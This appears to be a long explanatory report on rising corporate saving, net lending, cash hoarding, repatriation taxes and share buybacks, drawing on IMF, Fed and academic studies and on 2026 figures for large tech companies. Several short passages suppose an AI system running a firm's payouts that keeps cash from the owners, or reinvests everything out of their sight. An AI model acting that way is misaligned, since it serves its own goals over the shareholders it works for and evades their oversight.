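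The fall in the labour share, even if measured correctly, does not account for the whole rise in saving. Chen and colleagues found that the saving rate rose by 8.5 points between the early 1980s and 2009–2013, while the labour share fell by 5.4. Dividends rose by half a point. Together, saving and dividends rose by 3.6 points more than the labour share fell. By the accounting identity, lower taxes, interest and other payments must make up that difference, unless some of it comes from gaps in the data. Several declines could add up to this even though none was large enough to stand out as a trend.

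### Human owners

All of these causes can raise corporate saving while people own and run the firms. In the model, households own every share and managers act only for shareholders, yet the saving rate rises by half. A similar rise in the future would therefore not by itself show that AI systems had taken over decisions about profits. Governments might have cut taxes, or firms might have found it easier to replace workers with machines, while directors still decided what to do with the profit.

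Rich households owned a disproportionate share of the extra saving. *The Anatomy of the Global Saving Glut*, by Bauluz, Novokmet and Schularick, covers the United States, Europe and China over four decades and assigns corporate saving to the households that ultimately own the companies. On this measure, the richest tenth's share of household saving rose by 60 percent, and higher corporate saving was the most important source of the increase in their saving. Saving by middle-class households fell sharply.

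## Corporations as lenders, and the return to borrowing

Net lending across all sectors, including foreigners, adds up to zero, because every bond, loan or deposit that one party holds is another party's debt, and every share is a claim on the company that issued it.

The euro area's accounts for the year to March 2026 show how the balances relate to one another. They come from Banque de France's *Euro area economic and financial developments by institutional sector* (2026), which reproduces a European Central Bank (ECB) release.

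| Sector | Net lending (billions of euros) |
|---|---|
| Households | 688 |
| Non-financial corporations | 113 |
| Financial corporations | −1 |
| Government | −493 |
| *Euro area as a whole* | *307* |
| Rest of the world | −307 |

Households and non-financial companies together had 801 left after their own investment. Governments borrowed 493 of that, foreigners 307 and financial corporations 1. The companies' surplus was 0.9 percent of the area's net disposable income, and the households' surplus was 5.3 percent.

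The estimate of the companies' surplus for 2025 is also shaky. The previous release in the series, EIN Presswire's *Euro area economic and financial developments by institutional sector* (April 2026), put it at €62 billion. By July the ECB's figure was €92 billion, and its figure for the surplus of banks and other financial corporations had fallen by the same €30 billion.

Britain borrowed a net 2.8 percent of GDP from the rest of the world in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics' *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026). If British companies ran a surplus in that quarter, households and government together must have borrowed more than 2.8 percent of GDP.

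The balances always add up to zero, so they cannot show which sector moved first. If companies cancel orders for machines worth 10 and the machine makers absorb the loss, corporate investment and corporate saving both fall by 10, so the corporate surplus does not change. If the machine makers instead dismiss workers who earned 10, and those workers live off their savings, household lending falls by 10 and the corporate surplus rises by 10. If the workers cut their spending, the loss passes to the shops they used. A growing corporate surplus can therefore accompany a weak economy, and economists disagree about which causes the other.

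### From borrowers to lenders

Companies in the G7 countries were large net borrowers in the 1980s, but by the early 2000s they had become net lenders. The IMF's 2006 chapter *Awash with Cash* found that their net lending averaged a record 2.5 percent of the group's GDP in 2002–04. Over 2003 and 2004 it totaled $1.3 trillion, more than twice the combined current account surpluses of all emerging and developing countries. Many economists at the time attributed low interest rates to saving in emerging countries, and the IMF's comparison suggested that companies in rich countries might matter just as much.

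The change was not universal. Non-financial companies in France and Italy were still borrowing, while the balance of Japanese companies had improved by 6.3 percent of GDP since the mid-1990s.

The IMF broke down the change for non-financial companies between 2000 and 2004. The figures are G7 averages and do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Change from 2000 to 2004 | Percent of GDP |
|---|---|
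| Operating surplus | +0.4 |
| Income from abroad and other property income | +0.3 |
| Lower interest payments | +0.6 |
| Lower taxes | +0.3 |
| *Profit after interest and tax* | *+1.6* |
| less higher dividends | 0.9 |
| *Saving* | *+0.8* |
| plus lower capital spending | 2.2 |
| *Net lending* | *+3.0* |

About three quarters of the increase in corporate net lending came from lower capital spending rather than higher saving. The operating surplus hardly grew, and most of the extra profit came from smaller payments to lenders and governments.

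The IMF attributed about half of the fall in the investment ratio to the falling relative price of capital goods, which meant companies could spend less without buying fewer machines. On that estimate, roughly 1.1 points of the 3-point rise in net lending came from cheaper equipment, another 1.1 from companies buying less of it relative to GDP, and 0.8 from higher saving.

Some of the "lending" also paid for expansion. When an American company builds or buys a factory through a foreign subsidiary, the American accounts record a financial investment abroad, so the money counts towards net lending. The IMF calculated that if net direct investment abroad is added to domestic capital spending, American companies spent about as much in 2004 as in the late 1990s. Across the G7, companies used their surplus mainly to buy equities (including their own shares and stakes in foreign businesses) and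 build up cash, and less to repay debt.

Falling inflation also exaggerated the move from borrowing to lending. Suppose a firm owes 100 at 12 percent interest while prices rise by 10 percent a year. The national accounts deduct the full 12 in interest from its saving, even though inflation cuts the real value of its debt by about 10. If inflation stops and the interest rate drops to 2 percent, the firm's recorded saving rises by 10, although it is hardly better off.

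When the IMF corrected for this, its estimate of non-financial companies' average net borrowing in the 1980s fell by about half in the five G7 countries it could study, and the upward trend in corporate saving disappeared. Part of the long rise in corporate saving in rich countries may therefore be a side effect of lower inflation. The surplus of the early 2000s was a record even after the correction.

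The IMF expected the surplus to shrink over the next few years as investment recovered, though it doubted that companies would go back to heavy borrowing. Instead, the surplus grew after the 2008 financial crisis. A VoxEU column reports that the saving rate of American non-financial companies rose from around 16 percent of value added before the crisis to 21 percent in the years after it.

### Why companies did not invest the surplus

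Federal Reserve economists Gruber and Kamin (2015) tested whether the surplus resulted from slow growth or held growth back. In *The Corporate Saving Glut in the Aftermath of the Global Financial Crisis*, they compared what companies in the G7 actually invested with what the past relationship between investment and its usual determinants, including GDP growth, interest rates and profits, would have predicted.

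Investment fell during the crisis by about as much as the models predicted, but it started from a surprisingly low level. In many of the countries, it had already dropped below the predictions some years earlier. Suppose a model predicts investment of 12 percent of GDP before a crisis and 10 percent after it, and the actual figures are 11 and 9. The fall of 2 points matches the prediction, but investment is 1 point lower than predicted both before and after the crisis.

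Weak demand explains the fall in business investment after 2007 well. Naked Capitalism's *Explaining the Dearth of Private Investment* (2015), a reposted column based on IMF staff estimates, used the historical link between output and business investment and found that investment after 2007 was close to what the weak economy implied. In surveys, businesses typically named a lack of customers as their main problem. But the column measured the fall against forecasts made in spring 2007, which already included any weakness forecasters had noticed by then. Its estimate therefore cannot explain the earlier shortfall that Gruber and Kamin found.

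Both studies also involve some circularity, because corporate investment is part of GDP. If companies cut investment for reasons other than weak demand, GDP grows more slowly, and a model that predicts investment from GDP will attribute much of the cut to weak demand.

Companies may have been saving out of caution, building up reserves in case of another crisis. Gruber and Kamin doubt this because dividends and buybacks had been rising for about fifteen years, and a cautious company would normally hold on to its money. Their evidence covers whole economies, though, so some companies may have hoarded cash while others paid it out. In *Changing private investment activity requires higher fiscal deficits*, a commentary on the study, Mitchell notes that companies' holdings of cash and other liquid assets also rose after the crisis.

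According to Mitchell, Gruber and Kamin favour a shortage of profitable projects as the explanation. They reached this view mostly by ruling out other explanations. They did not observe the projects that companies rejected, so they could not tell whether companies lacked good projects or were reluctant to take them on.

Pressure to pay shareholders could produce the same figures. Equitable Growth's *The corporate savings glut and the economic possibilities of the future* points out that payouts might have risen because the financial system favors immediate payouts over long-term investment.

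Gruber and Kamin (2017), in *Corporate Buybacks and Capital Investment*, tested this last explanation on 26 OECD countries. Their basic equation, estimated for 1995–2008, was:

> Investment = 0.79 × last year's investment + 0.27 × this year's increase in GDP + 0.07 × last year's increase in GDP + 0.05 × profits + other terms

Each amount is relative to the capital stock, and the other terms include the cost of capital and a time trend. With GDP growth and the other terms unchanged, an extra 1 of profit goes with only 0.05 of extra investment in the same year. If the higher profit lasts, the carry-over from one year to the next eventually raises this to about 0.24 (0.05 divided by 0.21), so companies in these countries invested about a quarter of a lasting increase in profits. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the same equation shows investment rising when capital becomes more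 expensive, the opposite of what economists expect.

The economists used the equation to forecast investment for 2009–2014. The forecast was close on average, although companies in some countries, including Germany and Japan, invested noticeably less than predicted. When the economists added payouts to the equation and extended it to 2014, neither dividends nor buybacks had a statistically significant effect on investment. The countries where payouts rose most were not those where investment fell furthest short of the forecast.

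This counts against the simplest version of the payout story, in which every extra dollar for shareholders is a dollar less for equipment. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, because national averages can hide what happens inside companies. Gruber and Kamin cite several studies of American firms and industries with contrary findings. Almeida, Fos and Kronlund found that share buybacks were associated with lower investment. Gutierrez and Philippon found that American companies invested less than Tobin's q would suggest, partly because of corporate governance changes that encouraged buybacks.

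Tobin's q is the market value of firms divided by the replacement cost of their assets. When it is high, investors value a company's assets at more than it would cost to buy new ones, which normally makes expansion worthwhile. But a company that faces little competition can have a high q and few good projects, because its existing business is worth a lot while a second factory would mainly push down its own prices. A high q alongside low investment is therefore compatible with the idea that companies had run out of good projects.

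### High saving without a surplus

All these studies examine why companies had money left over after investing, which is a different question from how much of their income companies kept. The table compares four invented firms, each with a value added of 100.

| | Saving | Investment | Net lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a lot and invests all of it | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Keeps a little and invests all of it | 5 | 5 | 0 |
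| Keeps a lot and invests a little | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Keeps a lot and borrows to invest more | 20 | 30 | −10 |

The top two firms have the same net lending, although one retains four times as much as the other. The bottom firm reinvests all its saving and so appears, from its net lending alone, to have the least to spare. The third firm has the largest surplus, but it may have spent all 15 on buybacks, in which case its shareholders already have the cash.

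Companies can be net lenders even when their profit share is falling. Fernández (2026), in *Spain's 2025 sector accounts*, reports that Spanish non-financial companies were net lenders again in 2025, although profits fell as a share of their value added. Business investment was weak.

Non-financial companies in the euro area invest far more than they have left to lend. Eurostat's *Household saving rate decreases to 14.2% in the euro area* (2026) puts their operating surplus at 39.0 percent of value added in the second quarter of 2026, and their investment in fixed assets at 22.7 percent. The remaining 16.3 points had to cover taxes, interest, dividends and additions to inventories before anything was left to lend.

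Net lending is therefore a poor way to identify companies that accumulate capital instead of distributing income. A company that kept every dollar of profit and spent it on new plant would have a very high saving rate and zero net lending.

### Five technology companies in 2026

The largest American technology companies have recently moved from the third kind of firm towards the last. Murugaboopathy (2026), in an analysis for Reuters, totalled the cash flows of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle for January to September 2026. Their businesses generated a record $542.9 billion in cash, 29 percent more than a year earlier. Their capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion, mostly because of AI, and exceeded the cash they generated for the first time in data that begin in 2011.

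These figures use operating cash flow, which is the money a company's ordinary business brings in after it has paid suppliers, staff, interest and tax. The national accounts also deduct dividends to get saving. The example firm from the first section has operating cash flow of 30 and pays dividends of 10, so its saving is 20. After investing 18, it has what investors call free cash flow of 12, but its net lending is 2.

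Operating cash flow minus dividends roughly measures what the five companies saved. The table's 2025 figures for operating cash flow and capital spending are calculated from the growth rate and from the $143.5 billion of free cash flow that Murugaboopathy reports for that year.

| January to September, billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | about 421 | 542.9 |
| less dividends | 33.9 | 37.0 |
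| = approximate saving | about 387 | 505.9 |
| less capital spending | about 277 | 556.9 |
| = approximate net lending | about 110 | −51.0 |
| Buybacks | 81.8 | 13.6 |

Saving rose by about 31 percent, while net lending went from a surplus of about $110 billion to a deficit of $51 billion. These companies kept more profit than ever, but they spent all of it, and more, on data centres and other equipment. The fall in net lending therefore does not mean that they stopped retaining profits.

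A statistician would still make several corrections. Counting research as investment would raise saving, while counting pay in shares as wages would lower it. Another correction is for when customers pay. If they still owe the example firm 5 at the end of the year, its operating cash flow is 25 instead of 30, but its saving is still 20. Company reports also cover the whole world, whereas national accounts record a data centre that Microsoft builds in Ireland as Irish investment.

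Shareholders received 9.3 percent of the five companies' operating cash flow as dividends and buybacks, down from 27.4 percent a year earlier. Almost all of the cut came from buybacks, which dropped 83 percent. Alphabet and Meta bought back $66.5 billion of shares in the first nine months of 2025 and none in the same months of 2026. Dividends rose slightly, consistent with the older evidence that managers try to keep them smooth.

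Capital spending rose by about $280 billion. Higher operating cash flow covered about $122 billion of that, and lower buybacks covered another $68 billion. Most of the remaining third or so came from a change in the cash left after payouts, which went from a surplus of about $28 billion in 2025 to a shortfall of about $65 billion in 2026. The companies had to cover that shortfall by running down cash, borrowing or selling shares.

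Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion in the third quarter, but it spent $75.9 billion and raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt. Alphabet raised about $29 billion from debt and $12.4 billion from selling shares. Oracle had been spending more than its operations generated for longer. According to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026), Oracle's capital spending grew from 47 percent of operating cash flow in fiscal 2022 to 174 percent in fiscal 2026.

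Meta plans to raise $97.5 billion by selling new shares (Financial Express, 2026), nearly twice the $50.6 billion that all five companies paid out in the first nine months of the year. If the sale goes ahead, money will flow from investors to these companies on a large scale, the reverse of the buyback years. Selling bonds or shares also gives investors some say, because a company whose own saving doesn't cover its investment has to persuade them that its plans are worth funding.

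The borrowing will probably continue. In July 2026 analysts expected the five companies' yearly operating cash flow to rise by about $340 billion between 2025 and 2027, and their yearly capital spending to rise by about $534 billion, according to Khaleej Times.

These five companies are only part of the sector, and the official figures conflict on whether American non-financial companies as a group are lending or borrowing. The euro area shows no sign of a similar return to borrowing. Non-financial companies there increased their net lending from €92 billion in 2025 to €113 billion in the four quarters to March 2026, while their net investment fell.

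## Why firms hold so much cash

A company whose saving exceeds its investment can buy back shares, repay debt or keep the money. Its cash is the money it holds in bank deposits and short-term securities such as Treasury bills. Researchers usually divide cash by total assets, because a larger company needs more cash to cover its expenses.

In *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?* (2009), Bates, Kahle and Stulz found that the average ratio of cash to assets among American industrial firms rose from 10.5 percent in 1980 to 23.2 percent in 2006. By then the average firm could have repaid all its debt from its cash.

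In *The Evolution of Corporate Cash*, Graham and Leary studied nearly a century of data and found an earlier build-up of similar size. Cash ratios more than doubled in the first 25 years of the data, then fell back to their 1920 level by 1970. Firms new to the data account for the whole rise in the average since 1980. Within existing firms, the ratio has been flat or falling since the Second World War.

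New companies can raise the average ratio of cash to assets without holding much cash. Suppose ten firms each have assets of 100 and cash of 10. Five biotechnology firms then join the stock market, each with assets of 2, half of it cash. The average ratio rises from 10 to 23 percent, but cash as a share of all the firms' assets rises only from 10 to 10.4 percent.

In dollars, large firms matter most. Equitable Growth reported in January 2016 that American corporations held $1.9 trillion of cash. A year later, Equitable Growth's *What’s going to reduce U.S. corporate savings?* put Apple's holdings at about a quarter of a trillion dollars, with some 90 percent of it overseas. (Most of Apple's money was in securities with more than a year to run, which a strict definition of cash leaves out.)

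It is less clear what the largest holders have done since. The five technology companies in the previous section spent more than their cash flow in 2026, but they also raised money from investors, which may have kept their cash balances from falling.

### How much of the extra saving became cash

Chen and colleagues tested whether firms that saved more also built up more cash. They measured the trends in yearly saving and cash balance for about 18,000 listed firms, and divided both trends by each firm's average value added. They then compared firms, allowing for differences between countries and industries.

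Firms accumulated roughly 45 cents of each dollar of the trend increase in their saving as cash, according to an estimate that gives more weight to larger firms. The figure is 53 cents when every firm counts equally.

The 45 percent compares the rise in a firm's cash balance with the rise in its yearly saving, so it is not the share of extra saving that firms keep as cash. Suppose one firm's saving rises by 1 a year, from 20 to 30 over ten years, while a similar firm's stays at 20. The first firm saves 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 more than the second over the decade, but the regression predicts that its cash balance will end up only about 4.5 higher. The other 50 or so must have gone into equipment, buybacks, debt repayment or other assets.

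The result also does not show that higher saving caused firms to hold more cash. A firm that doubles in size will often double both its saving and its cash balance, and dividing by its average size over the whole period does not remove that growth. This may explain why Chen and colleagues found rising cash balances while Graham and Leary found flat or falling ratios within firms. Causation could also run the other way if directors cut the dividend to build a larger reserve. To isolate the effect of saving, an economist would need something that raised saving at some firms but gave them no other reason to want cash, such as a tax rebate awarded by lottery.

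A second regression, which uses net lending, adds to the doubt. Net lending is the saving left after investment, so it is closer to the money a firm can put in the bank. An extra dollar of trend net lending was associated with only 8 cents more cash in the weighted version and less than half a cent in the unweighted one, and neither figure is statistically different from zero. The link may have strengthened over time, since Chen and colleagues report in their 2017 summary that from the early 2000s firms became more likely to stockpile increases in net lending as cash.

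### Protection against a bad year

The most familiar reason to hold cash is precaution. The example firm from the first section has operating cash flow of 30 and spends 28 of it on investment and dividends. If its cash flow varies between 20 and 40, it needs a reserve of 8 to get through one bad year without borrowing or cutting that spending. If the range widens to between 10 and 50, it needs 18, although its average cash flow is still 30.

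Bates and colleagues found that cash ratios rose partly because cash flows had become riskier. Firms also held smaller inventories, and customers owed them less money. A firm can draw on its inventories and unpaid customer bills when it is short of money, so part of the extra cash replaced these older forms of protection.

If cash is a buffer, firms with more of it should cope better when credit tightens. *Firm Balance Sheet Liquidity, Monetary Policy Shocks, and Investment Dynamics* (2020) tested this using unexpected tightenings of monetary policy. When a firm's liquid assets were 10 percentage points lower as a share of total assets, its capital grew about 0.4 points less over the next two to three years. Firms with more debt also grew more slowly, but that difference disappeared once the study controlled for liquid assets. The effect is small for such a large difference in cash, and firms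 that keep big reserves may also be more careful in other ways.

Gruber and Kamin doubted that caution explained the corporate surplus, because payouts to shareholders were rising. But Bates and colleagues found, in an earlier version of their study, that the rise in average cash was concentrated among firms that paid no dividends. Those firms could have been building reserves while large, established companies paid out more.

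### Assets that cannot secure a loan

Research-intensive firms have an extra reason to hold cash, because intangible capital makes poor collateral. Chen and colleagues summarise Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Sim (2013) as arguing that the growing importance of intangible capital explains the rise in American corporate cash.

If they are right, cash should have risen most at firms that depend most on research. Consistent with this, Bates and colleagues found that rising research spending helped explain the increase in cash. Graham and Leary's new entrants also fit if many of them were young technology and biotechnology firms with few buildings or machines to pledge as collateral.

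But patents and software are also easy to move between countries on paper. A company can assign a patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use it, so much of the group's profit appears there. A link between research and cash could therefore reflect tax planning rather than difficulty borrowing. Where a firm keeps its cash helps distinguish these explanations, because a firm saving for its next project would normally want the money where it could spend it freely.

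### Profits left abroad

Until the end of 2017, the United States taxed most of its companies' foreign business profits only when the companies brought the money home. The rate was 35 percent, less any tax already paid abroad. If an Irish subsidiary earned 100 and paid 12.5 in Irish tax, its American parent owed up to 22.5 more when it brought the profit home. The parent could put off that tax indefinitely by leaving the money in the subsidiary.

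Foley, Hartzell, Titman and Twite (2007), in *Why Do Firms Hold So Much Cash?*, tested whether companies held more cash because of the tax on bringing foreign earnings home. Companies facing a larger tax bill did hold more cash, and they held it in the foreign subsidiaries whose earnings would be taxed most if brought home. Precaution does not explain why they kept it there, since a reserve is less useful if using it at home triggers a large tax bill.

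Using non-public data, Faulkender, Hankins and Petersen found in *Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash* that the increase in cash was concentrated in the foreign subsidiaries of multinationals, and that the usual precautionary motives explained only the cash held at home. They traced the foreign build-up to falling tax rates abroad and looser limits on shifting income there. Firms with intellectual property had the most scope to shift income.

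Taxes may explain where companies held their cash better than why they saved it. In a column that Yves (2017) reposted as *The Global Corporate Saving Glut*, Chen and colleagues report that firms with significant foreign income raised their saving rates more than other firms did. They did so because their profits grew faster, while trends in taxes and dividends were similar across the two groups. If the tax on bringing money home had been the main reason for the extra saving, these firms' dividends should have lagged further behind those of other firms.

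The 2017 tax law made it possible to test whether companies were keeping cash abroad to avoid tax. It charged a one-time tax on profits already abroad, 15.5 percent on those held in cash and 8 percent on the rest, whether or not companies brought them home. Most later foreign profits could return to the parent company free of federal tax. Keeping cash abroad no longer saved tax, so if that had been the reason, companies should have brought it back.

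Federal Reserve economists Smolyansky, Suarez and Tabova (2019) estimated in *U.S. Corporations' Repatriation of Offshore Profits* that U.S. companies brought home $777 billion in 2018 alone, about 78 percent of the cash they had held abroad.

This is strong evidence that tax had determined where companies held their cash, but weaker evidence about how much they wanted to hold. A transfer from an Irish subsidiary to its American parent leaves the group with the same amount of cash. The money may not have crossed the Atlantic, because a foreign subsidiary could already keep its dollars in a New York bank. The group's cash falls only if the money leaves the company, as it does in a share buyback. The Federal Reserve economists found that buybacks rose sharply in 2018 among the firms that had held the most cash abroad, so the old tax had probably held back some payouts. However, the same law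 cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent, and the higher profits that followed may have funded some of the buybacks.

### Managers who keep the money

A company may also keep cash because its managers want it to. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow*, argued that this problem is worst in companies with a lot of money and few good projects. By free cash flow he meant the money left after a company has funded every project that earns more than its cost of capital. (The free cash flow that investors usually quote is a looser measure.)

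Shareholders would be better off receiving all of this money, but managers lose from paying it out. They control less afterwards and may have to persuade investors to fund the next project. They also tend to gain power and pay as the company grows. Jensen therefore expected managers to keep the money and spend some of it on projects worth less than they cost.

Suppose a company spends 100 on a project that will earn 5 a year indefinitely, when its shareholders could earn 8 percent on investments of similar risk. The project is worth 5 ÷ 0.08 = 62.5, so the owners have lost 37.5 even though the company reports a profit every year. Jensen's example was the American oil industry, which kept spending heavily on exploration in the early 1980s despite poor returns. He favoured debt as a remedy because managers risk bankruptcy if they skip an interest payment, but not if they decide against raising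 a dividend.

Of the four motives, this one is the most relevant to the worry about AI-run firms. A company that keeps cash for emergencies, for research or to avoid tax may well be doing so for its owners' benefit, but the managers Jensen describes keep it from the owners, and they can do so legally. An AI system that decided what a firm paid out could also keep cash from the owners if its goals favoured growth over payouts.

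Managers can build up a large cash balance as a precaution or out of self-interest, so researchers look for cases in which the two motives would lead to different behavior. A common method is to estimate how much cash a firm would normally hold given its size, risk and research spending, then check whether firms with weak shareholder control hold more. If the estimate leaves out a real need for cash, the money held to meet that need will look like hoarding.

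Dittmar, Mahrt-Smith and Servaes (2003), in *International Corporate Governance and Corporate Cash Holdings*, compared firms across 45 countries. They found that firms held up to twice as much cash where the law protected shareholders poorly as where it protected them well. Firms also held more cash when outside funds were easier to get. This is the opposite of what one would expect if poor protection made it harder to raise money and firms held cash as a precaution.

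Gao, Harford and Li (2013), in *Determinants of Corporate Cash Policy*, found that private American firms held about half as much cash as listed ones, although precaution should lead them to hold more because they usually find it harder to raise money. They attributed the gap to managers of listed companies, who are often less closely controlled by their owners. Private and listed firms differ in many other ways, though, and no study can measure them all.

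These comparisons show how much cash firms hold but don't explain why the amount grew. Bates and colleagues found no consistent evidence that conflicts between managers and shareholders contributed to the rise in American firms' cash ratios after 1980. Other researchers use share prices to test whether investors value a dollar of a firm's cash at less than a dollar when its managers face little oversight.

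A small cash balance does not show that a firm's output is reaching households. Harford, Mansi and Maxwell (2008), in *Corporate Governance and Firm Cash Holdings in the US*, found that American firms with weaker shareholder rights held less cash than others because their managers spent it quickly on acquisitions and capital projects. An AI-run firm that reinvested everything would also have little cash, so a search for unusually large balances would miss it.

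## Dividends, share buybacks and what shareholders receive

A company can give money to its shareholders by paying a dividend or by buying back some of its shares. National accountants subtract dividends, but not buybacks, when they calculate corporate saving. They treat a buyback as the reverse of a share issue and record it in the financial account, alongside loans and deposits. A company that switches from dividends to buybacks therefore appears to save more.

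The example firm pays dividends of 10. In the last column of the table, its directors replace half of that with buybacks.

| | Dividends only | Half dividends, half buybacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operating surplus after taxes and interest | 30 | 30 |
| less dividends | 10 | 5 |
| = gross saving | 20 | 25 |
| less investment | 18 | 18 |
| = net lending | 2 | 7 |
| less buybacks | 0 | 5 |
| = left to repay debt | 2 | 2 |
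| *Cash that shareholders receive* | *10* | *10* |

The switch also lowers households' recorded income by 5, because money from selling shares does not count as income. If households spend as much as before, their recorded saving falls by 5 too. A move to buybacks can therefore produce, on paper, a small version of the worldwide pattern of rising corporate saving and falling household saving.

### Whether a buyback is a distribution

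Suppose the example firm has 100 shares worth 2 each. If it pays a total dividend of 5, each share should fall to 1.95, and the shareholders have 195 in shares and 5 in cash. If it instead spends the 5 on buying back 2.5 shares, the other 97.5 are still worth 2 each, and the shareholders again have 195 in shares and 5 in cash. The case for counting buybacks as distributions rests on these equal totals. Taxes aside, the only difference is that every shareholder receives a dividend, while a buyback pays only those who sell, and they give up part of their stake.

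Chen and colleagues consider the statisticians' convention reasonable. A firm that issues shares and then buys back the same value of shares has not changed its saving, and the convention records no change. They add that buybacks and dividends are not perfect substitutes, because governments often tax them differently and tax authorities may limit buybacks.

Directors also treat dividends and buybacks differently. In La Nación's *Recompras de acciones y dividendos* (2026), Jane Shoemake of the asset manager Janus Henderson describes dividends as a long-term commitment and buybacks as a payment that managers can adjust when their priorities change. She says banks increasingly use buybacks to return surplus capital without committing to permanently higher dividends. Alphabet and Meta, for example, cut their buybacks in 2026 while they spent more on AI, although technology companies worldwide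 still bought back more shares than any other sector in the second quarter, according to Janus Henderson.

### An adjusted measure of saving

To see how much the convention matters, one can subtract net buybacks from saving:

> Adjusted saving = gross saving − (buybacks − new shares issued)

This is the same as deducting wages, taxes, interest and net payout from value added, where net payout means dividends plus buybacks minus new shares issued. The example firm's adjusted saving is 20 in both columns of the table. The measure also handles the case that Chen and colleagues raise, because a share issue and a buyback of equal size cancel out.

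Adjusted saving counts money raised from investors as if the firm had earned it. If the example firm sells new shares for 30 to build a second factory, its adjusted saving rises from 20 to 50, although it has earned nothing extra. Meta's planned share sale would raise its adjusted saving in the same way. Adjusted saving is useful for checking whether buybacks explain a rise in ordinary saving, but it is a poor replacement for that measure.

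### How much of the rise buybacks explain

Chen and colleagues compared trends in saving with trends in buybacks, using the same listed firms as in their work on cash. If one firm's saving rate had a trend 1 percentage point higher than another's, the trend in its net buybacks relative to value added was typically only 0.16 points higher. The other 0.84 points would remain in adjusted saving. At that ratio, net buybacks would account for about 1.4 points of the 8.7-point rise in these companies' saving rate, though the estimate is compatible with anything from under half a point to about 2.4 points.

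Buybacks explain somewhat more of the improvement in net lending. An extra point of trend net lending went with 0.25 points of extra net buybacks.

Gruber and Kamin give buybacks more weight, suggesting, as Chen and colleagues describe it, that changes in buybacks can explain a significant part of the increase in corporate saving. The regression could miss part of what Gruber and Kamin saw in the G7's national totals, because it compares firms after removing what was common to their country or industry. Suppose buybacks at every American firm rise by 3 percent of value added, whether the firm's saving rises by 1 point or by 10. The regression would show no link between saving and buybacks, even though adjusted saving at every firm would be 3 points lower than without the rise in buybacks.

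In *Why Are Corporate Payouts So High in the 2000s?*, Kahle and Stulz found that listed American industrial firms paid more than three times as much in dividends and buybacks per year in 2000–2019 as in 1971–1999, after inflation. Higher corporate income accounts for 37 percent of the increase, and a higher payout rate for the other 63 percent. Financial economists worried about "disappearing dividends" around the turn of the century, as Kahle and Stulz (2020) note in *Are Corporate Payouts Abnormally High in the 2000s?*, but the later public complaint was that companies paid out too much.

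Because these firms paid out a larger part of their income, subtracting their buybacks would reduce the rise in their saving and might even eliminate it. The result would depend on how many new shares they issued.

### Payouts in 2025 and 2026

Companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American listed companies, spent a record $1.02 trillion on buybacks in the twelve months to September 2025, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500 Q3 2025 buybacks post modest 6.2% gain to $249.0 billion* (2025). That is about four fifths of the undistributed profits of all American corporations after depreciation, which average about $1.26 trillion for 2025 in the FRED figures. Much of the profit that American statisticians call undistributed may therefore already have reached shareholders, although subtracting all these buybacks overstates the adjustment because it ignores new share issues.

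Buybacks explain much less of the latest increase in undistributed profits. S&P 500 companies repurchased $825.4 billion of shares in the first nine months of 2026, 15 percent more than in the same months of 2025. The figures come from the research firm Birinyi Associates, as reported in an AI-generated news item, 金融界's *鲁宾称2026年前三季度标普500成分股公司回购8254亿美元，创同期历史新高* (2026). Buybacks therefore rose by about $144 billion a year, while undistributed profits rose by $538 billion a year between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. The periods do not match exactly, but higher buybacks could account for only about a quarter of the rise in undistributed profits.

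American companies paid $186.8 billion in dividends in the second quarter of 2026 (Randall, 2026, *US dividend growth hits 8.7% in Q2 as AI cash flows surge*). Buybacks averaged about $275 billion a quarter, so they probably made up around three fifths of the cash that large American companies paid to shareholders.

Worldwide, buybacks were a smaller share of payouts, at 43 percent in the second quarter. La Nación reports Janus Henderson's totals for that quarter as $572 billion of buybacks and $757.8 billion of dividends. (Many European companies pay their yearly dividend then, which lowers the buyback share.) The accounting convention therefore matters more for American saving than for the global trend, which may be another reason why Gruber and Kamin put more weight on buybacks than Chen and colleagues did.

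Announced buybacks are larger still. Reuters' *Les rachats d'actions viennent d'atteindre un record annuel* (2026) cites a count by the data company EPFR of more than $1.4 trillion in American buyback authorisations by 26 October. This was a record, even though fewer than 1,000 companies had announced one, compared with 1,270 in all of 2025. An authorisation only permits a company to buy back shares, so it should not be counted in what shareholders received.

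### Whether payouts starve investment

Critics of buybacks argue that companies pay out money they should spend on equipment, research or wages. *Buybacks, Capital Flows, and Investment* (Fried 2019) quotes a 2014 article by one such critic, Lazonick, on 449 S&P 500 companies that were publicly listed throughout 2003–2012. These companies spent 54 percent of their net income, $2.4 trillion, on buybacks and another 37 percent on dividends. Lazonick concluded that this left very little for productive investment or higher pay.

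The remaining 9 percent understates the money companies had available, because net income is calculated after subtracting wages, research and depreciation. The example firm's net income is 16. If it paid out 91 percent of that, it would still have gross saving of about 15.4, enough to replace the 14 of capital that wears out each year and expand slightly. Fried and Wang (2018), in *Are Buybacks Really Shortchanging Investment?*, object that the ratio ignores what companies actually spend on research. Lazonick's complaint about pay is harder to settle with these figures, because a company could have paid its workers more and reported less profit, and no payout ratio can show how much it should have paid them.

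Fried and Wang's main objection is that critics count what companies pay out to shareholders but not what companies receive when they issue shares. They calculate net payouts by subtracting the value of these shares, which they divide in *Short-Termism and Shareholder Payouts* (2017) into shares issued to raise cash, pay employees and acquire assets. S&P 500 companies paid out $7 trillion in 2007–2016, over 96 percent of their net income. But in *Short-Termism and Capital Flows*, Fried and Wang (2019) calculate that net payouts by all listed American companies were only 41 percent of net income.

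The figure drops from 96 to 41 percent both because Fried and Wang subtract new share sales and because they move from the S&P 500 to all listed companies. Suppose a large company earns 100 and pays out 96, while a small one earns nothing and sells new shares for 40. Their combined net payout is 56 percent of income, but the large company has still paid out 96 percent of its own. The 41 percent figure is therefore good evidence that listed companies as a group had money to invest, but weaker evidence against the charge that large companies invested too little.

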